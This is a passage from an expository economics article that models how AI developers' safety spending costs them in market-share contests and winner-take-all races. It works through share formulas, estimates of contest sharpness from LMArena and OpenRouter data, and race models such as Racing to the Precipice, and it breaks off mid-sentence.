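# Safety spending that raises perceived quality and safety spending that slows capability: what each costs AI developers in market-share contests and winner-take-all races

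## Contests, market shares and the two kinds of precaution

In the economics of AI safety, a precaution is anything on which an AI developer spends money, time or computing power to make its systems less likely to do harm. Some precautions make a product more reliable in ways that buyers notice, which attracts customers. Others delay a product or limit what it can do, which gives rivals an advantage. Economists analyse both kinds with models of contests, in which several parties spend resources to win all or part of a prize. In these models, the net cost of extra safety is what the developer spends on the work, plus any loss or minus any gain from the change in its chances against rivals.

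Reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make as confidently as true ones, is a precaution that buyers notice. In May 2026 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model. On prompts about high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance, the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT‑5.3 Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). OpenAI ran that test itself, and the update also changed the model's tone and its use of past chats, so outsiders cannot tell how many customers the accuracy alone won or kept. But people do run into such errors, and even subtle changes in a chatbot's accuracy or tone can set off a backlash, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

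A developer might pause training of a more powerful model for three months so that its staff can test what the unfinished model can do. Customers don't see this testing, and two rivals that carry on training may get a product out first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that people in the industry raise this objection to proposals to slow down: a laboratory that slows its research may lose commercial leadership. Gan models three laboratories moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. On the model's illustrative numbers, a laboratory that cuts the share of its computing power going to capability research from 50% to 25% arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18, about four months behind rivals that keep to the old pace.

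### Scores and shares

Both examples change a developer's position relative to the other two, which a contest model represents with a number, here called the score, $A$. The score rises with capability (what the developer's models can do) and with perceived quality (quality as customers judge it, which may differ from the quality they get). It stands for the mixture of test results, reputation and daily experience that makes a customer choose one product over another or, in a race, for how close a developer is to the finish. Nobody publishes such a score.

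With three developers, the share formula turns scores into shares of the prize:

$$\text{share of developer } i = \frac{A_i^r}{A_1^r + A_2^r + A_3^r}$$

The exponent $r$ is the sharpness of the contest: how strongly a difference in scores becomes a difference in shares. Take two developers with a score of 100 and one with 110. At $r = 1$ the leader's share is 110 divided by 310, or 35.5%, and each rival gets 32.3%. At $r = 3$ the formula cubes the scores first. The leader's 110 becomes 1,331,000, each rival's 100 becomes 1,000,000, and the leader's share is 1,331,000 divided by 3,331,000, or 40.0%, against 30.0% for each rival. The scores have not moved, yet the leader's margin over each rival has grown from about three percentage points to ten. Higher values of $r$ carry this further:

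| Sharpness $r$ | Developer with score 110 | Each developer with score 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 56.5% | 21.8% |
| 50 | 98.3% | 0.8% |

Only the ratios of the scores matter here. Scores of 10, 10 and 11 would give the same table, because the leader's odds against either rival would still be 1.1 to the power $r$.

Other models of AI competition use formulas that look different but are nearly equivalent. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) models companies that sell access to language models. Each company offers a value $V$, the quality of its answers less the price, and its share of demand is proportional to $e^{\beta V}$, with some customers free to buy from nobody. Gan gives each laboratory a chance of winning proportional to $e^{-\kappa T}$, where $T$ is its arrival date in months. If the score is defined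 as $e^{V}$ in the first model and $e^{-T}$ in the second, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are the sharpness. Gan sets $\kappa$ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning.

A sharpness value has meaning only relative to the scale used to measure the score. Gan's 0.075 applies to months and the 3 in the worked example applies to an invented scale, so the smaller number does not imply a milder contest.

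How sharp a contest is depends on how accurately customers judge products in a market, and on how uncertain the technology is in a race. In the market that Artola Velasco and colleagues describe, customers have noisy estimates of what each company offers, so some pick the worse product. As $\beta$ grows, these mistakes become rarer, and in the limit everyone buys the best offer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries racing to build superintelligence and includes a parameter for technological uncertainty. In the limit as that parameter falls to zero, even the smallest advantage in capability guarantees a win.

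### Three ways to award a prize

Suppose the prize is 30 billion dollars, the scores are again 100, 100 and 110, and $r$ is 1. In a share contest, the market divides the money according to the formula, so the leader receives 10.6 billion and each rival 9.7 billion. In a winner-take-all race, one developer gets the whole prize. The formula may set each developer's odds of winning, which gives the leader a 35.5% chance of the full 30 billion and a 64.5% chance of nothing, or the best performer may always win, however narrow its lead.

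*Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) fits all three rules into one formula for two players. When the parameter $r$ is 1, the formula gives each player's share of the prize under proportional division, or their probability of winning all of it in a lottery. As $r$ goes to infinity, the best performer takes the whole prize. A developer that cares only about its average winnings should value a 35.5% share and a 35.5% chance equally, and in theory it puts the same effort into both contests. In the paper's laboratory experiment, however, participants spent more in the lottery than under proportional division, and they spent the most when the best performer took everything.

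Cason and colleagues also separate effort from performance. A player's performance is effort multiplied by luck, and the prize follows performance. This matters most under the best-performer rule, where luck means a developer with a handicap can still win. If we extend their set-up to three developers and draw each one's luck evenly from between zero and twice the average, a developer whose effort produces 5% less performance than its rivals' wins 30.1% of the time instead of 33.3%. With very little luck in the outcome, the same 5% would reduce its chance of winning far more.

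### A race to an invention or the division of a market

Whether AI companies are in a winner-take-all race or a share contest depends on what one takes the prize to be. In a winner-take-all race, the first company to reach some very valuable capability gets most of the reward. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the rewards of being first as market share, access to the best talent and data, and the power to set industry standards. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Firms in their model split scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

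So far, customers seem to be dividing the market among AI developers rather than giving it all to one winner. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, that many applications use several models at once. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of AI chat assistants in late 2025. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% used two or more assistants, and the average was 2.83. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that usage has spread across developers as the top of the performance rankings has become more crowded.

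The first two findings probably overstate how divided the market is. People who buy through a marketplace for many models are the most inclined to use many models. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through technology forums, and nearly 80% of their respondents used an assistant daily. An even division of customers also does not show that sharpness is low. Artola Velasco and colleagues treat each task, such as fact retrieval or coding, as a separate game. If three developers were each slightly better than the others at one of three equally large tasks, and customers always chose the best, every task would be winner-take-all, yet each developer would have a third of the market.

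We also can't tell from today's market what would happen at a decisive invention, which may still lie ahead. The market-share and winner-take-all models can also both apply at once. In Gan's baseline, each laboratory keeps a value of its own whether it wins or loses, and the contested prize is three times that value. Unless a catastrophe destroys everyone's stake, the winner ends with four times what a loser has.

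### The sign of a precaution

The two kinds of precaution in the opening examples differ in how they affect the developer's score. A precaution is quality-raising if one more unit of it raises the score, because customers notice the result and value it. It is slowing if one more unit lowers the score, because it delays or limits capability. The proportional change in the score from one more unit is the precaution's score effect, written $+e$ for quality-raising precautions and $-d$ for slowing ones. For example, if one more unit of testing has $d = 0.02$, a developer's score falls from 100 to 98. A precaution that customers never notice and that delays nothing has a score effect of zero and costs the developer only the money spent on it. The sign of the score effect doesn't measure the developer's intentions or how much harm the precaution prevents.

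Many models assume from the start whether safety slows a developer down. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that plays safe in a round pays a cost and advances 1.0 steps, while one that plays unsafe advances 1.5. Over an average race of nine rounds, a company that always plays safe covers 9 steps and one that never does covers 13.5. The prize goes to the leader, or is split between the leaders if they tie. The rules therefore make safety slow a company down, although an unsafe winner risks losing everything at the end. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes instead that extra safety training never makes a model less useful. This is easier to accept because the paper covers everyday errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophes.

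In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) describe a safety tax, the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safe, which can be large, small or nonexistent. It may be nonexistent where buyers consider a system good only if it is safe. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it was both capable and safe. They add that a maker that enables self-driving on motorways but disables it in cities does give up performance for safety. The same product can therefore include some precautions that make it more attractive to buyers and others that reduce its performance.

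The same precaution can raise perceived quality for one customer and lower it for another. Tsoy gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot, asked about cancelling a booking, gives unqualified legal advice and damages the agency's reputation. Such a firm will pay for a filter that stops the chatbot from giving legal advice, but a private user who wanted the advice may go elsewhere. Awan and colleagues found that hallucination and content filtering were their respondents' most common frustrations, and that the content policy of Grok, xAI's assistant, attracted users. Their survey used a convenience sample of 388 people, so it shows that both groups of customers exist but not how large each one is.

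Fradkin found that use of a new model climbs quickly and settles within weeks, which suggests that a month's delay hurts a developer more just before a rival's launch than in a quiet season. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can push firms to deploy prematurely, but that firms may instead hold back to free-ride on what their rivals' experiments reveal, so waiting need not hurt a firm in second place. Safety work that raises quality also loses value over time. OpenAI began replacing GPT‑5.5 Instant on 6 August 2026, three months after its release (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026), and accuracy that impresses buyers in one season may be the least they expect in the next.

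The effect of further safety spending also depends on how much a developer has already spent. In Tsoy's model a firm's cost per unit of output is $a + b/n^{\beta}$, where $n$ is the effective amount of safety training data, $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, $b$ scales the cost of its remaining errors and $\beta$ (a different quantity from the sharpness above) measures how easily the model learns. If $\beta$ is set at one half for illustration, the errors cost $b/100$ with 10,000 examples. Another 30,000 examples bring that down to $b/200$, and the next halving takes 120,000 more, so each example in the later batch saves one eighth as much as each in the earlier one. Under Tsoy's assumption the gain shrinks but never reaches zero. With a content filter, further spending can eventually lower the score, because a filter that at first blocks requests almost nobody wants answered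 may start to block ordinary ones as the developer tightens it. The complaints about filtering in Awan and colleagues' survey suggest that, for some users, some products are already past that point.

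## The cost of a precaution when developers compete for market share

In a market-share contest, the share formula is enough to calculate the net cost of one more unit of a precaution (the net marginal cost of safety).

### From a change in the score to a sum of money

Let $V$ be the value of the whole market, meaning what customers pay over some period minus the cost of serving them. A developer with a share $p$ of the market, and a total outlay $C$ on precautions, has the payoff

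$$\text{payoff} = V \cdot p - C$$

The developer's other costs stay the same whatever it decides about the precaution, so we can leave them out.

Now suppose the developer's score rises by 1% while its rivals' scores stay where they are. The top of the share formula, $A^r$, grows by about $r$ percent. The bottom grows too, because it includes the developer's own $A^r$, but only by $r \cdot p$ percent, since that term makes up a fraction $p$ of the total. The share therefore grows by $r(1-p)$ percent of itself, which is $r \cdot p(1-p)$ percentage points. In the notation of calculus,

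$$\frac{dp}{d \ln A} = r \, p(1-p)$$

With three equal developers and $r = 1$, the rule gives one third times two thirds, or 0.222 percentage points. The share formula gives 101/301, or 33.555%, which is also 0.222 points above one third. The rule is less accurate for large changes in the score, but one unit of a precaution should change the score only slightly.

One more unit of either kind of precaution costs an outlay $c$. With its score effect of $+e$, a quality-raising unit wins market value of $V \cdot r \cdot p(1-p) \cdot e$. A slowing unit, at $-d$, loses $V \cdot r \cdot p(1-p) \cdot d$. The net marginal costs are:

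$$\text{quality-raising: } \; c - V r \, p(1-p) \, e \qquad\qquad \text{slowing: } \; c + V r \, p(1-p) \, d$$

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, derives the same market term in a model that contains only slowing precautions. Each player decides how tightly to restrict a risky technology, and tighter restrictions make it both safer and weaker. The players compete under the share formula, which Polborn reads either as a chance of winning or as a share of the benefits. Among $N$ equal players, the reward for loosening the restrictions slightly is proportional to the sharpness, the prize and $(N-1)/N^2$, which equals $p(1-p)$ when every player's share is $1/N$. This fraction is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten, so competitive pressure on each player weakens as the field grows. Restraint costs no money in Polborn's main model ($c = 0$),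 so a cautious player loses only share.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Three equal developers share a market worth 100 billion dollars, and $r$ is 1. One unit of either precaution costs 100 million dollars. A unit of the quality-raising precaution increases the score by 0.2%, and a unit of the slowing precaution reduces it by 0.5%.

For each developer, $V \cdot r \cdot p(1-p)$ is 100 billion dollars times two ninths, or 22.2 billion, so a 1% change in the score is worth 222 million. Each unit of safety spending takes 100 million dollars out of the developer's budget. The quality-raising unit brings in 0.2% of 22.2 billion, about 44 million, so its net cost is about 56 million. The slowing unit loses another 0.5% of 22.2 billion, about 111 million, so its net cost is about 211 million, nearly four times as much.

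The quality-raising unit still has a net cost in this example. It would pay for itself if it raised the score by 0.45% instead of 0.2%, if the market were worth 225 billion dollars, or if $r$ were 2.25. Because these three quantities multiply each other, a precaution that would lose money in a small, weakly contested market may be worth buying for commercial reasons in a large, sharply contested one.

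A developer that moves resources to safety instead of buying more has no separate outlay to count. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a developer splits its computing power between performance and safety. Performance grows as the computing power used for it raised to an exponent, which is one half in one of their illustrations. A developer that moves 1% of its performance computing to safety then loses about 0.5% of its performance, which matches the $d$ in our example. Its cost is the 111 million dollars of lost market value, and adding another 100 million for the computing power would count the same resource twice.

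### Which developers gain or lose the most

The term $p(1-p)$ is largest when a developer has half the market. The table keeps the invented numbers and changes only the developer's share.

| Share of the market | Value of a 1% change in the score | Net cost of a quality-raising unit | Net cost of a slowing unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 million | $82 million | $145 million |
| 20% | $160 million | $68 million | $180 million |
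| 33.3% | $222 million | $56 million | $211 million |
| 50% | $250 million | $50 million | $225 million |
| 80% | $160 million | $68 million | $180 million |

A developer with about half the market has the most to gain from a precaution that customers like and the most to lose from one that holds its product back, because it has many customers to lose and many left to win. Precautions matter less to a small developer, which has few customers to lose, or to a dominant one, which has few left to win.

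A slowing precaution takes a larger fraction of a small developer's income, even though it takes more dollars from a large one. The slowing unit takes 45 million dollars of market value from a developer with a 10% share, or 0.45% of what that developer earns in the market. It takes 125 million from a developer with half the market, or only 0.25% of its earnings. The 100 million outlay is also 1% of the smaller developer's earnings and 0.2% of the larger one's. A small laboratory therefore has some grounds to complain that a slowing precaution hurts it more.

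### How sharp the market for language models is

All of these figures assume that $r$ is 1. No published study seems to estimate $r$ directly, but several come close enough to suggest a range.

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, uses votes from LMArena, a public website where a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before learning their names. The site picks the two models at random, so a model can't do better just because it attracts a certain kind of user. Caoui related 85,257 of these comparisons, from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, to the models' results on a 0-to-100 index of benchmark tests. Ten more points on the index raised the logarithm of a model's odds of winning by between 0.31 and 0.36, depending on the specification. At 0.34, a model with a ten-point lead over an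 otherwise identical rival would win about 58% of the votes that pick a winner.

If we treat the index as the score, this converts into a sharpness, $r$, that depends on the model's index value, because one point is a larger proportional change for a weak model than for a strong one. At the average index value in Caoui's data, 38, $r$ is about 1.3. At 70, near the top of the range in mid-2025, it is about 2.4. These conversions are ours, and they inherit a weakness of the index, because a step from 20 to 21 may not mean as much to a user as a step from 60 to 61.

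Several features of LMArena probably push these figures up. Voters see no prices and lose nothing by switching, and Caoui notes that these technically minded users may notice small differences in quality more than most people do. Votes also don't reflect conveniences such as having Google's Gemini inside Gmail. But a vote judges a single answer, which may be unusually good or bad, whereas someone choosing a subscription has seen many answers, so such variation averages out. Choices between products should therefore respond more to quality than choices between answers, which would push the figures down.

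Caoui's method also suggests a way to measure a precaution without knowing $r$, since only the products $r \cdot e$ and $r \cdot d$ enter the formula. A tentative answer, with qualifiers and disclaimers, lowered the log odds by about 0.22 compared with a neutral one. If a precaution made one in 43 neutral answers tentative, the log odds would fall by about 0.005 on average, which is the $r \cdot d$ of the invented example. Some of the tentative answers behind the 0.22 estimate may also have been worse in other ways, so this is a rough guide to magnitude.

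Studies of paying customers have better data on prices but worse data on quality. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which supersedes an earlier analysis by Fradkin, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. To estimate the effect of price, they compared companies that host the same open-source model, so model quality was identical. A 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more usage. They give no equivalent figure for quality.

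Their first regressions also show how easily the effects of quality and price are confused. When they ignored differences between models, the response to a 1% lower price was only 0.55%, because good models tend to be both expensive and popular. The response doubled when they accounted for those differences. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on OpenRouter, plots price against usage across all models and finds almost no relationship: a 10% lower price goes with 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. This doesn't show that customers ignore price, because the comparison doesn't separate price from quality. A simple comparison of quality and usage would also understate $r$, since better models cost more.

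The price figures give a crude estimate of the sharpness, $r$. In Demirer and colleagues' data, a model with one more point on the benchmark index costs about 3.9% more. If that premium equals what buyers think the point is worth, the point adds about 4.3% to usage (3.9 times 1.1). At an index of 40, one point is 2.5% of the score, so $r$ would be about 1.7. This is reassuringly within the range from LMArena, but the estimate is weak. Customers switch between two hosts of an identical model more readily than between two different models, and a model's price reflects its costs as well as its value. The index alone explains only about 10% of the variation in prices.

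Newer data have not settled the matter. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper, covers 27 weeks up to February 2026. Individual prices hardly changed, so Lisk grouped models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models, and estimated demand, assuming that customers first lean towards open-source or proprietary models. In these estimates, a 1% higher price reduced a product's usage by about 0.8%, or 1.1% under a different assumption about the size of the market. Lisk includes quality only as a control and reports no coefficient for it.

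Lisk's more robust finding is that customers who leave a product are far more likely to choose another from the same group. The effect of one product's price on another's usage was about 15 times as strong within a group as between groups, whereas the share formula assumes that every rival loses customers in proportion to its share. A proprietary developer may therefore be competing in a contest smaller than the whole market, but one where differences in appeal matter more. In Lisk's model, any difference in appeal between products counts about four and a half times as much within a group as the basic coefficients imply.

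Market shares also shift a lot after new releases. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share peaked at 50% in early 2025 after it released Claude 3.5 and 3.7, and Google's then rose to just over 40% after Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. The ten models that accounted for about 60% of usage in December 2025 had accounted for about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February. These swings suggest that customers respond strongly to better products. But each release changed price, speed and novelty along with quality, so the change in share divided by the change in quality doesn't measure $r$.

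There is also no reason to expect a single value for all customers. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models with an average index of 51, while people who wanted translations used models that averaged 32 and seem to have gained little from extra capability. On Azure, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others put over 90% of their usage into one. Firms that rarely divide their work among models may not react to a small improvement for months, and may then move everything at once.

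A range of roughly 1.3 to 2.4 is therefore only a reasonable working guess for chat products on the benchmark scale. In the invented example, the quality-raising unit has a net cost of about 42 million dollars at 1.3 but a net gain of about 7 million at 2.4. The slowing unit's net cost rises from about 244 million to about 367 million over the same range. On this evidence, we can't tell whether a modest improvement in perceived quality pays for itself, but the slowing precaution is expensive at either end of the range.

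### Prices, rivals and the size of the market

The formula holds three things still that move in real markets, and they bend the result in different directions.

The assumption that prices stay fixed is close to true within the life of one model, at least for closed-source models. In usage-weighted data from Demirer and colleagues, closed-source models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-source models. But a developer chooses a new price when it releases a new model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) adds price to the share formula, making a firm's share proportional to $K^{\theta} e^{-\text{price}}$, where $K$ is the capability of its models and $\theta$ corresponds to $r$. In this model, a developer whose capability slips by 0.5% can keep its share by cutting its price by $0.005\,\theta$. It can also charge more after an improvement.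 Being able to adjust its price can only help the developer, so assuming fixed prices makes both kinds of precaution look somewhat more costly than they are. For a single small unit of precaution the difference is slight, because a developer that already charges its most profitable price gains almost nothing by adjusting it a little.

Developers may not be charging that price, though. If a 1% price rise reduces usage by only 0.8%, as Lisk estimates, a developer could increase its revenue by charging more. Lisk suggests that laboratories may be holding prices down to attract users who will later find it costly to leave. If so, $V$ should include a customer's value in later years as well as this year. A larger $V$ makes precautions that raise quality cheaper and those that slow capability more expensive.

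Rivals' reactions also change the net cost of a precaution. If all three developers in the example adopt the same precaution, whether it raises quality or slows capability, each keeps a third of the market and spends 100 million dollars. Matching by rivals therefore moves the net cost of either kind of precaution towards the 100 million dollars spent. Price reactions tend to have the same effect, since a rival usually cuts its price against a stronger competitor and can raise it against a weaker one. Rivals may also lack the computing power to serve everyone who wants to leave a developer that has slowed down. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* includes a limit on computing power in its market.

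The cost of a slowing precaution also depends on whether rivals match it. In Polborn's game the danger depends only on the least careful player, so a player who is more careful than the rest loses strength and makes nobody safer. All players end up taking the same level of care, and complete recklessness is always a possible outcome. Polborn adds that players who move in turn, instead of all at once, can avoid settling on an outcome that is worse for everyone. Rivals might therefore follow a laboratory that announces a pause first. But a rival could also speed up to take advantage of the pause, and the precaution would then cost more than the formula gives.

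Finally, the formula assumes a market of fixed size, in which every customer won comes from a rival. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), each potential customer has a minimum quality below which they won't buy at all, so a better model brings new customers into the market and a worse one can drive some out. The income gained from a better model and the income lost from a worse one are then both larger than the formula gives. Lisk's main estimates assume that half of the potential market lies outside OpenRouter. If half of the potential market in our example were buying from nobody, a developer with a third of actual sales would have a sixth of potential sales. The market term would then be 25% larger, because $1-p$ would be five sixths instead of two thirds. The quality-raising unit would cost about 44 million dollars net instead of 56 million, and the slowing unit about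 239 million instead of 211 million.

Releases on OpenRouter suggest that an improvement can also win fewer new customers than the formula implies. Demirer and colleagues compared usage in the 20 days before and after several launches. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, seems to have expanded the market, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its users almost one for one from Anthropic's earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison can't rule out that something else changed on the same days. It also can't show how many of those users would have left Anthropic without the new release, which determines how much the improvement was worth.

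## The cost of the same precaution in a winner-take-all race

If one developer gets the whole 100 billion dollars and the other two get nothing, the cost of a precaution depends on how the winner is decided. The scores may only set each developer's odds, the best performer may always win, or the prize may go to whoever reaches some goal first, in which case only speed counts until the race is over.

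### A lottery with weighted odds

In a weighted lottery, the market-share formula gives each developer's chance of winning. For a developer that cares only about its average winnings, the two hypothetical precautions therefore cost the same as in the divided market, about 56 million dollars net for the quality-raising unit and 211 million for the slowing one. But a company that would go bankrupt if it lost pays for the precaution whether it wins or loses, and it may prefer to keep the money rather than buy a slightly better chance of winning.

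### When the best performer wins

Cason and colleagues calculated the equilibrium of a contest that the best performer always wins. In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own effort. Two players compete for a prize of 100. A player's effort $x$ costs $x^2/100$, and its performance is that effort multiplied by a random number that averages 1. The random number falls anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 in the version with little luck, and anywhere between 0 and 2 in the version with more luck.

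We can work out the value of a little more performance from the equilibrium efforts, because a player keeps adding effort until 1% more of it costs as much as it brings in. Raising effort $x$ by 1% adds $0.01 \times 2x^2/100$ to the player's costs, which is 1.0 at an effort of 70.7 and 0.24 at an effort of 34.6.

| Luck | How the contest awards the prize | Equilibrium effort | Value of 1% more performance |
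|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Best performer takes all | 70.7 | 1.0 |
| Little | Weighted lottery or proportional division | 34.6 | 0.24 |
| More | Best performer takes all | 50.0 | 0.5 |
| More | Weighted lottery or proportional division | 31.1 | 0.19 |

A player loses the same amounts when its performance falls by 1%. A precaution that slows a player by 1% is therefore about four times as expensive when the best performer wins and luck matters little, and about 2.6 times as expensive when luck matters more. A precaution that improves performance by 1% is worth more by the same multiples.

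Under the best-performer rule with little luck, the two players in equilibrium together spend 100 to win a prize of 100, so each has an expected payoff of zero. In the lottery, each has an expected payoff of 38. A developer competing under the best-performer rule therefore has no expected surplus to spend on a precaution that loses money, even if its managers want to take it.

Our example has three developers, so we extend the race to three players. When luck ranges from 0 to 2, a 1% change in performance moves a developer's chance of winning by 0.67 percentage points, three times the 0.222 points in a share contest at $r = 1$. For small changes, this race therefore behaves like a contest with a sharpness of 3. When luck ranges only from 0.5 to 1.5, the equivalent sharpness is 5.25. We calculated both sharpness figures ourselves.

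### The invented precautions in a sharper contest

The table prices the two precautions again and changes only the sharpness.

| Sharpness $r$ | Value of a 1% change in the score | Net cost of the quality-raising unit | Net cost of the slowing unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $222 million | $56 million | $211 million |
| 3 | $667 million | −$33 million | $433 million |
| 5.25 | $1,167 million | −$133 million | $683 million |

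At a sharpness of 3, a unit of safety spending that raises perceived quality earns 33 million dollars more than it costs, while a unit that slows capability costs more than twice what it did at a sharpness of 1. Sharper competition magnifies a precaution's effect, whether that is a gain or a loss. People who disagree about whether competition rewards or punishes safety may therefore both be right, if they have different precautions in mind.

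The table holds the rivals' scores still, and at high values of $r$ it may describe a situation that can't last. Suppose each further unit of score costs a developer the same amount of money. If $n$ equal developers all spent what the formula recommends, each would be left with

$$\frac{V\,[\,n - r(n-1)\,]}{n^2}$$

Each developer's expected profit is negative when $r$ is greater than $n/(n-1)$, which is 1.5 for three developers and 2 for two. At $r = 3$, each of the three would spend 67 billion dollars on a chance worth 33 billion, and would do better to spend nothing. But if everyone else spent nothing, a small sum would win the prize. No fixed level of spending is therefore stable for three equal developers, so some may drop out, or their spending may swing unpredictably.

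The problem is less severe when costs rise faster than effort. If costs grow with the square of effort, as in Cason and colleagues' model, three equal developers just break even at $r = 3$. Their best-performer contest also has no equilibrium in fixed efforts when luck plays a very small role. The figures for sharp contests are best read as the cost of one more unit to a developer that is already in the race and cannot recover its earlier spending.

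### When only the arrival date counts

In a race to arrive first, such as the one Gan models, customers have no products to compare until a developer arrives. Work that will make the eventual product more reliable doesn't change a developer's score if it delays nothing, and lowers the score if it takes staff or computing power away from the race. Research on hallucinations that wins customers for a chatbot can therefore be a precaution that slows a developer in a race to AGI.

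Reliability can still pay by making the prize more valuable. If one more unit adds $\Delta V$ to what the winner earns, a developer with a chance $p$ of winning gains $p \cdot \Delta V$ on average. The net marginal cost becomes

$$c + V r\,p(1-p)\,d - p\,\Delta V$$

where $d$ is now the damage done by delay. Suppose that the quality-raising unit delays nothing and adds 0.2% to the prize, or 200 million dollars. Each of three equal developers gains a third of that on average, about 67 million, so the unit has a net cost of 33 million. This is less than the 56 million it cost in the divided market at $r = 1$, because a larger prize is worth something to a developer even if its odds don't change.

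This benefit exists only if the prize depends on trust. If the winner sells a service that people could do without, buyers will pay less for an unreliable version or refuse it. A hospital, for example, can keep relying on its doctors until it trusts an AI system. But if the prize is a lead in research, or a technology so useful that buyers will tolerate its faults, reliability may add almost nothing to $V$.

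Even where trust matters, a developer may do better to add the reliability after it has won. If it waits, it pays the 100 million dollars only if it wins, which averages 33 million, and it still collects the 67 million. Waiting therefore turns an average loss of 33 million into an average gain of 33 million. More generally, a developer with probability $p$ of winning gains by waiting unless the work would cost more than $1/p$ times as much later. That threshold is three times the current cost for one of three equal developers and ten times for one of ten, so a crowded race strengthens the case for waiting.

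Late work on reliability could cost that much if developers have to build reliability into a system during training and can't add it afterwards, or if an early failure drives customers away for good. If late work costs little more than early work, developers have almost no commercial reason to slow down for reliability before the race ends.

On Gan's illustrative figure of 0.075 per month, a one-month delay also lowers a laboratory's chance of winning against two equal rivals by about 1.7 percentage points. If the prize is $100 billion, the expected loss is about $1.7 billion. Reliability work that takes a month would have to raise the prize by about 5% to make up for the delay alone.

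### Race models in which safety only slows a developer

The best-known models of AI races don't include customers. In these models, a precaution never raises a developer's score and benefits the developer only by preventing a disaster that would spoil the prize.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model $n$ teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - h$, where $h$ measures hostility between the teams. At $h = 1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

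When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount $z$ raises its chance of winning by $z/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $s \cdot h$ to it. But it also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which costs it $z$ times its $1/n$ chance of winning. The gain and the loss balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{n h}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The loss, $z/n$, is the $p \cdot \Delta V$ of the last section in another form, since the team protects a prize that it has only one chance in $n$ of winning. With three teams, $\mu = 1$ and $h = 1$, each chooses a safety level of one third, so the race ends in disaster two times out of three. With five teams the figure is 80%. If $\mu$ is 3, so that differences in skill far outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting corners, three teams choose full safety.

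If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can use its lead to be safer. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead of the second team and $h$ is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win only with a level below 0.3, so it could expect at most 0.3 from winning. Letting the leader win would give it the same expected payoff, 0.5 times 0.6. The second team therefore has no reason to cut corners, and 0.6 is the leader's equilibrium level. A leader with a tiny lead chooses almost no safety. Averaged over all the possible leads, three teams with $\mu = 1$ and $h = 1$ end in disaster 75% of the time, compared with 67% when they know nothing about any team's capability.

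This agrees with AI governance scholar Allan Dafoe's description of competitive pressure as the slope of the line linking a competitor's investment to its chance of winning. The line is flat for a competitor so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference, and steep when rivals are level and investment determines performance. A precaution that slows capability should therefore reduce a runaway leader's chance of winning very little.

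The pressure also falls if the winner shares the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong and colleagues' model a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits. If all the teams valued donated money as highly as money they kept, a promise to donate half would have the same effect as halving the hostility between them. With three teams, $\mu = 1$ and $h = 1$, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 53%. If the teams considered the donations worthless, the promise would change nothing. The cost of safety depends on the gap between what a developer gets by winning and what it gets by losing, which a shared prize narrows.

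Polborn's results hold for a divided prize as well as for a single winner, and in either case sharpness determines how much recklessness competition produces. His players dread a catastrophe far more than they want to win. If losing safely is worth 0 to a player and a catastrophe is worth −1, winning is worth $\pi$, which may be as small as 0.1. Equal players can settle on a given level of restraint only if

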